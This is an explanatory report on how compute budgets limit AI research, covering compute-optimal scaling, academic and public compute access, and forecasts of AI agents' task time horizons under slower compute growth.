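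When a laboratory cuts experiments to make room for a larger final run, it first has to either drop its larger tests or try fewer designs. If it drops the larger tests, it has to extrapolate further and is more likely to make the mistake in the table. If it tries fewer designs, it may never find B and is less likely to discover new methods. The cuts may do little visible harm to the next model, because its design rests on experiments the laboratory has already done, but they would weaken the model after that.

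## The largest experiment a fixed budget allows

A researcher with a $100,000 cloud credit has to choose between one large run and many small ones, as a laboratory does. The credit is about 1/90,000 of what OpenAI was on course to spend on research computing in 2025. The size of the model it can train depends on how many operations it buys and how the researcher splits them between parameters and training tokens.

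### Splitting compute between parameters and tokens

By the counting formula, a run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP could train 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best split (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each level. The smallest models had too few parameters to learn much from the text, and the largest saw too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. The best number of parameters grew as compute^0.49 and the best number of tokens as compute^0.51. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for parameters.

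A 2020 study from OpenAI, however, had put the exponent for parameters at 0.73, and most large models since then had gained parameters while still training on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's own Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have 40 to 70 billion. They trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

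Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become the usual rule of thumb. Substituting it into the counting formula gives compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 × parameters². Therefore:

parameters ≈ √(compute ÷ 120)

tokens ≈ 20 × parameters

For a run of 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP, this gives 10.1 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 10 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for the same amount of compute.

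The ratio stays nearly constant because parameters and data reduce the loss in a similar way. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

E is the floor on the loss. If α and β are equal, the split with the lowest loss has (B ÷ A)^(1/α) tokens per parameter at any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with both exponents at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. But α and β may not be exactly equal. Under the method that gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about 70%.

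### What $100,000 buys

Suppose the researcher pays $2.50 per H100-hour, which is between the March 2026 contract price and the October index of completed rentals. The credit then buys 40,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the total is about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives a model with 22 billion parameters, trained on 440 billion tokens. The run would take about seven months on one server with eight H100s, or 26 days on eight servers.

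Model size grows only with the square root of the money spent, so an error in the price causes a proportionally smaller error in the size. At the lowest marketplace rate of October 2026, $1.49, the credit would train a model with 28 billion parameters. Azure's rate of $6.98 is 4.7 times as high, but the credit would still train a model with 13 billion parameters, smaller by a factor of 2.2.

A researcher can also depart somewhat from the 20-token rule. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from the chip maker Cerebras, gives a formula fitted to the Chinchilla results:

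relative increase in loss ≈ 0.023 × (ln √(20 ÷ r))²

Here r is the number of tokens per parameter. A model with half the recommended parameters and twice the tokens has r = 80, and its loss is about 1.1% higher. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), this is the same increase as wasting a fifth of the compute would cause.

Developers who expect many users often accept a much larger penalty, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At that ratio, the $100,000 credit would train a model with only 2.2 billion parameters, on 4.3 trillion tokens. A researcher who is comparing training methods and won't serve the model to anyone has little reason to train it this way.

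### One run or many

If the researcher divides the credit equally among k runs, each run gets 1/k of the compute and each model is smaller by a factor of √k. With a hundred runs, each model is a tenth the size of the model a single run could train. The table gives the number of parameters in each model at $2.74 per H100-hour, the October 2026 index price.

| Budget | Total compute (FLOP) | One run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
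|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 6.6 billion | 2.1 billion | 660 million |
| $100,000 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 21 billion | 6.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| $1 million | 5.3 × 10^23 | 66 billion | 21 billion | 6.6 billion |

A million dollars now buys almost as much compute as DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

Splitting the budget into runs of equal size is seldom the best way to spend it. Laboratories test designs at several sizes, and the small runs are cheap. Three runs with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the largest run's compute add only 11% to its cost. Comparing two designs this way doubles the total. With $100,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, a researcher could train both designs at four sizes, with the largest run of each using about 15 billion parameters and 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

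That is just enough to get the right answer for the two invented designs in the previous section, where design B starts behind but overtakes design A at about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. In the researcher's largest runs, B's loss would be about 0.25% lower than A's, a difference small enough that chance variation between runs might hide it. With $10,000, the largest runs would use 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and A would still be 0.7% ahead.

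### Limits other than money

A credit usually has an expiry date, and the provider may also set a quota, which is a cap on how many chips the customer can use at once. Together they limit how much of the credit is usable:

usable chip-hours = the smaller of (credit ÷ price) and (quota × hours until expiry)

At $2.50 an hour, $100,000 of credit pays for 40,000 chip-hours. If the researcher has a quota of eight GPUs and the credit expires after three months, they can use only about 17,500 of those hours. More than half the credit goes unused, and the largest model they can train shrinks from 22 billion parameters to 14.5 billion. Eight GPUs would be enough to use all the credit if it lasted a year. Any time the researcher spends preparing data or fixing code before the first run also counts against the deadline.

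Memory is another limit. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. The 22-billion-parameter model needs about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100s of 80 gigabytes each. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,100 gigabytes, so it must be spread over at least two servers with a fast link between them, unless the researcher uses slower methods that save memory.

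Cloud companies also limit reservations. In early 2024, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, let customers reserve up to 512 GPUs for at most 14 days, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024). Epoch AI still gave this as the initial limit in 2025, with the option of extending later. AWS has since raised the maximum to 182 days. Its *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists limits of 64 servers in one reservation and 256 across several. At eight GPUs per server, 256 servers would have 2,048 GPUs. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and the $5.97 an hour that Amazon charged for prepaid blocks in October 2026.

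| Reservation | Compute (FLOP) | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 GPUs for 14 days | 2.5 × 10^23 | 45 billion parameters | $1.0 million |
| 512 GPUs for 182 days | 3.2 × 10^24 | 160 billion parameters | $13 million |
| 2,048 GPUs for 182 days | 1.3 × 10^25 | 330 billion parameters | $53 million |

Even the old limit would hardly have constrained a researcher with $100,000, because at Amazon's rate that pays for 512 GPUs for only 33 hours. The longer reservations matter to start-ups and well-funded institutes. The compute in the middle row is about what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

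### What academic researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions. Of these, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and most relied on their institution's own machines. A typical researcher could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks at better-equipped institutions. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several servers. The researchers responded to invitations on Twitter, in Slack channels and by word of mouth, so the percentages are only a rough guide to academia as a whole.

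Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such hardware would take to train existing models, by timing a few steps of each run and extrapolating to the whole. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of openly published language models, on four GPUs of each kind. The RTX 3090 is a gaming card that cost about $1,300. The last column adds the cost of renting the H100s at the October 2026 index price.

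| Parameters | RTX 3090s | A100s | H100s | Rent for the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | $530 |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days | $2,100 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days | $8,200 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days | $18,000 |

The paper's title comes from the 1-billion-parameter model. A machine with four H100s costs $130,000 and trains it in 8 days, while a machine with two RTX 3090s costs $4,000 and takes 108 days. The cheaper machine does more training per dollar, since it costs about 1/32 as much and takes 13.5 times as long. But its owner can complete only three runs a year, which is too few to find out why a first run failed and still compare several designs.

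Renting looks much cheaper than buying for an occasional run. The $130,000 would pay for about 62 rented runs, and the owner would have to keep the machine busy for 16 months to do as many. Khandelwal and colleagues found that owning is cheaper for an institution that uses its hardware constantly. An eight-A100 server cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from AWS for five years. Few academics have even $2,000 to spend on cloud computing, which is the main obstacle to renting for an occasional run.

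The training times in the table depend on careful tuning. Among runs that fitted in memory, default settings took 4.3 times as long on average. That slowdown halves the size of the largest model a budget can train, about the same reduction as paying Azure's rate instead of the cheapest one. With good settings, the 40% utilisation assumed above seems reasonable. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 6.9-billion-parameter one took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Finishing in 69 days requires running the four H100s at about half their peak speed.

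### Whether compute is what holds researchers back

In 2022 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked American AI researchers what limited their work, and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

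The respondents had probably already chosen questions they had enough compute to study. Gelles and Kinoshita accepted this explanation in AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), saying that academics without much compute had settled into subfields and projects that need less of it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A survey of people's actual projects cannot count the ones they never considered. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about having enough in future, especially the academics among them.

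The survey was also completed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and large language models have since become far more central to AI research. In the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at three out of five or lower. Only 17% trained language models of any size from scratch, while 70–80% used GPUs for work such as adapting existing models. The two surveys are largely compatible, because most researchers had roughly enough compute for the work they were doing, but the amount they had partly determined which work they did.

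This affects how a government should distribute compute. Gelles and colleagues warn that offering compute to everyone could widen the gap between researchers, because heavy users are likely to be the quickest to apply for more. Their respondents most often wanted grant money, which they could spend on compute, data or staff.

### Public and donated compute

The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a two-year pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on public supercomputers, along with computing and software donated by companies. The pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. That month, the NSF began turning it into a permanent service, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The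 money pays for coordination, training and a single website for applications.

The NAIRR pilot is small by the standards of AI companies. In 2024 CSET estimated its capacity at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in Summit, an old supercomputer due for retirement that October. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists about 1,360 H100-class chips at five sites, as well as older GPUs. OpenAI had about 1,250 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The pilot served around 360 teams and educators a year. If they shared all 1,360 chips equally, each would get about 33,000 chip-hours a year, worth roughly $90,000 at the October 2026 price. The real average must be lower, since the same machines serve other research.

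Applicants for a full NAIRR project submit a proposal of up to three pages. They get a decision within three months, wait another one to three weeks for access, and must use the allocation within a year. They must also publish their results. Start-up projects are for testing code and estimating needs. Applicants for these get a decision within two weeks, but the projects are limited to one machine, three months and a capped amount of computing, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

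Company donations range from a few servers to very large allocations. The table shows the largest model one team could train using the whole of each donation at 40% utilisation.

| Donor | Amount | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least four servers for at least a month | 17 billion parameters, with eight H100s per server |
| Voltage Park, a cloud company | One million H100-hours in total | 110 billion parameters |
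| Microsoft | Up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for science projects | 78 billion parameters, at $6.98 an hour |

The Nvidia figure comes from TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026), the second figure comes from Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), and the Microsoft figure comes from AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. At Azure's list price, Microsoft's $3.5 million buys about 500,000 H100-hours, which would have cost $1.4 million at the index price. Donors can also withdraw. In January 2026 Dahan listed the clouds of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause", although by June Nvidia was offering servers, whether or not it had ever stopped.

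Some selected teams can get much more. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (Granted, 2026), a post by a company that sells grant-writing software, describes a NAIRR track that gives teams access to thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reported in August that the NSF is also setting up regional hubs, initially 10, in a $100 million programme. According to Granted, that money pays for coordination and training, and members must supply their own computing.

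Public GPUs are scarce elsewhere too. In Canada's 2025 competition for national computing time, projects received on average 31% of the GPU time they requested, compared with 84% of the ordinary computing time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). A team that planned one large run and received 31% of the GPU time would have to shrink its model to 56% of the planned size.

AI safety researchers can apply to NAIRR on the same terms as others, and its priorities include AI interpretability, security and trust. OpenAI and Anthropic also donate access to their models. For many safety questions, this access is more useful than chips for training a new model, because the researcher wants to know how an existing model behaves. Adapting an open model is also cheap. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or around $80 worth of H100 time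 at 40% utilisation. But unless the researcher adjusts only a small part of the model, the run needs the memory of at least 14 H100s, so a safety researcher at a university may be able to afford the experiment but have no machine that can run it.

### Which results hold at larger scale

A small experiment is a good substitute for a large one only if its result holds in a bigger model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for the main improvements in language models between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 over that period. Gundlach and colleagues examined which changes were responsible and whether researchers could have seen their benefits in small models.

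Many changes to a model's design seem to save about the same share of compute in large models as in small ones. Researchers took a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time, such as the way it encodes word order. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. The researchers then trained modern Transformers and versions without the main improvements since 2017 at a range of sizes. As the models grew, the loss fell at nearly the same rate for both. A change of this kind that saves 30% of the compute in a small model should therefore save about 30% in a large one.

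Multiplying even these gains together overstates their combined effect. Measured one at a time, the improvements should have made the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of model it replaced, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. A researcher with a small budget should therefore save some of it for testing the most promising changes together.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers behaved differently, because its benefit grew with scale. The saving was about 8-fold at an easy target for the loss and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

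| Change | Saving in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and their benefits depend on the size of the training run. In the smallest runs, all the improvements together, including published estimates for those the study did not test, reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 100.

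Chinchilla's rule corrects an earlier one based on runs that were too small. Many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters, and at those sizes its recommended split worked about as well as Chinchilla's. The two rules diverged only at larger scales, where developers spent the most money. Hoffmann and colleagues used larger models and matched each run's training schedule to its length, which the earlier study had not done. Their fixed-budget runs went up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the split they inferred worked at almost 200 times that compute. At 40% utilisation and the October 2026 price, one of those largest runs would now cost about $5,700, so a university group can afford some good evidence about scaling.

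Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated much further than that. Their own models had no more than 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold saving depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents. When the researchers varied that difference by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, but the exact multiples could be quite wrong. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap.

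A Transformer run at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $25,000 today, so a well-funded group could check part of the extrapolation directly. The LSTM would cost more because it processes tokens one after another and uses GPUs less efficiently. A fair comparison would also need many trial runs to find the LSTM's best settings. The same problem arises with any new design that might do better at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may make small models worse but large ones better.

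## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this length as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Compute also grew at a steady exponential rate over this period, so a slowdown in compute might also slow growth in the time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the size of this effect.

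### From compute to time horizon

Their model has four main quantities:

- Y, the 50% time horizon in minutes
- C, training compute
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, an algorithmic multiplier, which rises as better methods get more out of each FLOP

If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A:

Y = F(A × C)

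F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This growth rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when A^β grows more slowly. It therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, and while compute grows this fast, half of the adjustment takes only months.

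Putting the two equations together gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a laboratory's R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the formula becomes:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

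The horizon and compute each grew at a constant rate, so under this theory γ must also have been constant. Because the growth rates are logarithmic, a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the growth rate of compute, and the horizon then takes twice as long to double.

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. The table uses this 0.89 ratio.

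| R&D compute grows each year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5.8 months |
| 4-fold | 6.8 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months |
| 2-fold | 13.6 months |
| 1.4-fold | 28 months |

The last row is roughly what better chips would provide if spending stopped rising.

### How well the evidence supports the model

Any two series that grow steadily will fit a formula like this, even if neither causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested part of the formula on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that the developer trained with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

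The researchers estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model got far fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest. The researchers adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, which raised R² to 0.949.

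The straight line holds over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, but two families are a small sample. A curve that flattens at the top fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The test also can't check the second equation, because methods don't change within a family.

OpenAI's division of its compute also casts doubt on the model. With λ/β at 0.95, a laboratory would get the longest horizon by giving about half of its R&D compute to training runs, but OpenAI gave its final runs only about a tenth in 2024. OpenAI is unlikely to have misallocated its compute that badly, so the model probably leaves out some drawbacks of a larger final run, such as the time it takes and the expense of serving a bigger model.

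### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

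AI agents would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if compute stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach one-month tasks seven years late. This delay is longer because the horizon at 80% is shorter than at 50%, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would come only about two years late, but if γ falls as compute rises, as the flattening curve suggests, that delay would be seven years.

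The longest delays are the least certain because they depend on spending after 2030, which OpenAI had not projected. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative and released a web tool that shows how the time horizon would change over time under any other compute path.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

The model assumes that only experimental compute limits progress in methods. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

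The assumption matters because better methods have contributed about as much as extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues use METR's data and their own estimate of γ to calculate that better methods have made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives similar estimates of three- to fourfold. At 3.5-fold a year, a result that costs $1 billion this year would cost about $290 million next year on the same chips. If methods kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, cutting annual compute growth from fourfold to twofold would slow the horizon's growth by 26%, rather than 50%.

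In an appendix, the researchers add labour, L, to the equation for methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The weight on labour, α, is about 0.67 for OpenAI. With this weight, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45%. The reduction is close to 50% despite labour's large weight because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, so labour added little to growth.

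AI agents that do research could make effective labour grow much faster than staff numbers. They could also create a feedback loop, in which better methods produce better agents, which find better methods. With the figures above and fixed compute, this loop accelerates only if each doubling of A raises effective labour at least threefold. Below that, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

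The appendix's formula also assumes that labour can replace compute to a particular degree. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this degree from data on leading laboratories, but their results depended on the specification. In one, researchers could replace compute fairly easily. In another, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, extra researchers achieved little without more chips.

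METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

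Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Agents may first speed up the parts of research that use few chips, such as writing code, leaving experiments as a larger share of the remaining work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, argued that this implied coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers achieved.

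The speed-up may also have a cause other than agents. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, points out that OpenAI's progress had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic had a single speed-up of similar size in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speed-ups if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI did. Both causes could have contributed, but OpenAI's earlier speed-up makes it harder to credit agents with most of Anthropic's gain.

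Some improvements in methods also need larger training runs before they help, as the Transformer did. If compute stopped growing, laboratories would miss such gains however many researchers they had. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this to matter little, guessing that companies measure their progress every few months. Compute grows only modestly in that time, so most of the progress they measure must come from methods that already work at the current scale. Companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

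Better training data is another partial substitute for compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the 3.5-fold estimate. The experiment covered only pretraining at a very small scale, so it would have missed gains from reinforcement learning and from designs that work best in large models.

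### Faster progress in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human task times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

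Compute growth alone can't explain this pace. With γ and λ/β at their earlier values, R&D compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the horizon would double only every 6.8 months. If training compute grew fourfold a year and γ stayed at 0.454, A would have to grow about 40-fold a year to match the faster pace.

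Methods in the ordinary sense probably didn't improve that much, because A in this model includes every gain that doesn't come from training compute, even the gain from letting a model work longer on each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, noted that OpenAI's o1 and o3 had begun to use more compute during inference. The paper expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have.

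Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the faster pace. It started as a small part of training, so laboratories could increase it much faster than their total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

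Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

### The fall in pretraining loss

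Pretraining has also sped up, but later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models (models before reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines it as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token.

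In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give figures from four to ten times.

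If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), a year of fourfold growth in compute lowers a loss of 0.9 by about 0.06. OpenAI's loss therefore fell just over a third as fast as expected from steady compute growth until early 2026, and about two and a half times as fast as expected afterwards.

Growth in compute could explain the fall in loss over the whole period. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute, which would lower a loss of 0.91 to about 0.75. The match is partly luck, since the exponent comes from ordinary text rather than code and the calculation ignores any gains from better methods. The timing of the fall is harder to explain.

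gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. It had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements in larger runs, using chips that it had bought in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

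Anthropic's loss curve supports this explanation. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as Techkoll reported. The two companies used different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Part of the break in OpenAI's curve could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and that the sample of code was small. Raschka would like the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would show more directly how much of the fall compute explains.

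The faster growth in time horizons began before the break in pretraining loss, so the break can't have caused it. METR's and Epoch AI's broad capability indices show no break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes. Kaplan made a similar point about large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll.

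### Forecasts that treat spending as the limit

Compute was still growing fast in 2026, so the data from that year don't show what happens when growth slows. They do change the starting point for any slowdown. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

| Horizon doubles every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
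| 3.6 months (2026 pace) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months (2019–2025 pace) | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 14 months (half the 2019–2025 pace) | December 2029 | Early 2034 |

Even if growth immediately slowed to half its old rate, AI would be able to do one-month tasks about three years before the 2033 forecast. A slowdown in spending now matters more for longer tasks. If the true horizon is about 12 hours rather than 27, the dates would be 4 to 17 months later, depending on the table row.

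AI's horizon on real work may lag much further behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons at 80% reliability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or about three years at the 2019–2025 pace.

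If AI progress in 2026 is fast mainly because of reinforcement learning and OpenAI repairing its pretraining, progress should slow towards the rate that compute growth allows. Forecasts based on spending would then be roughly right about the speed of progress after 2027, though they started from too low a level.

If AI systems that do research are the main cause of progress, it could keep accelerating after spending slows. OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. But a laboratory has to divide its compute between running these systems and running their experiments. Slower spending would slow both, unless better methods reduced the agents' compute needs fast enough to compensate.
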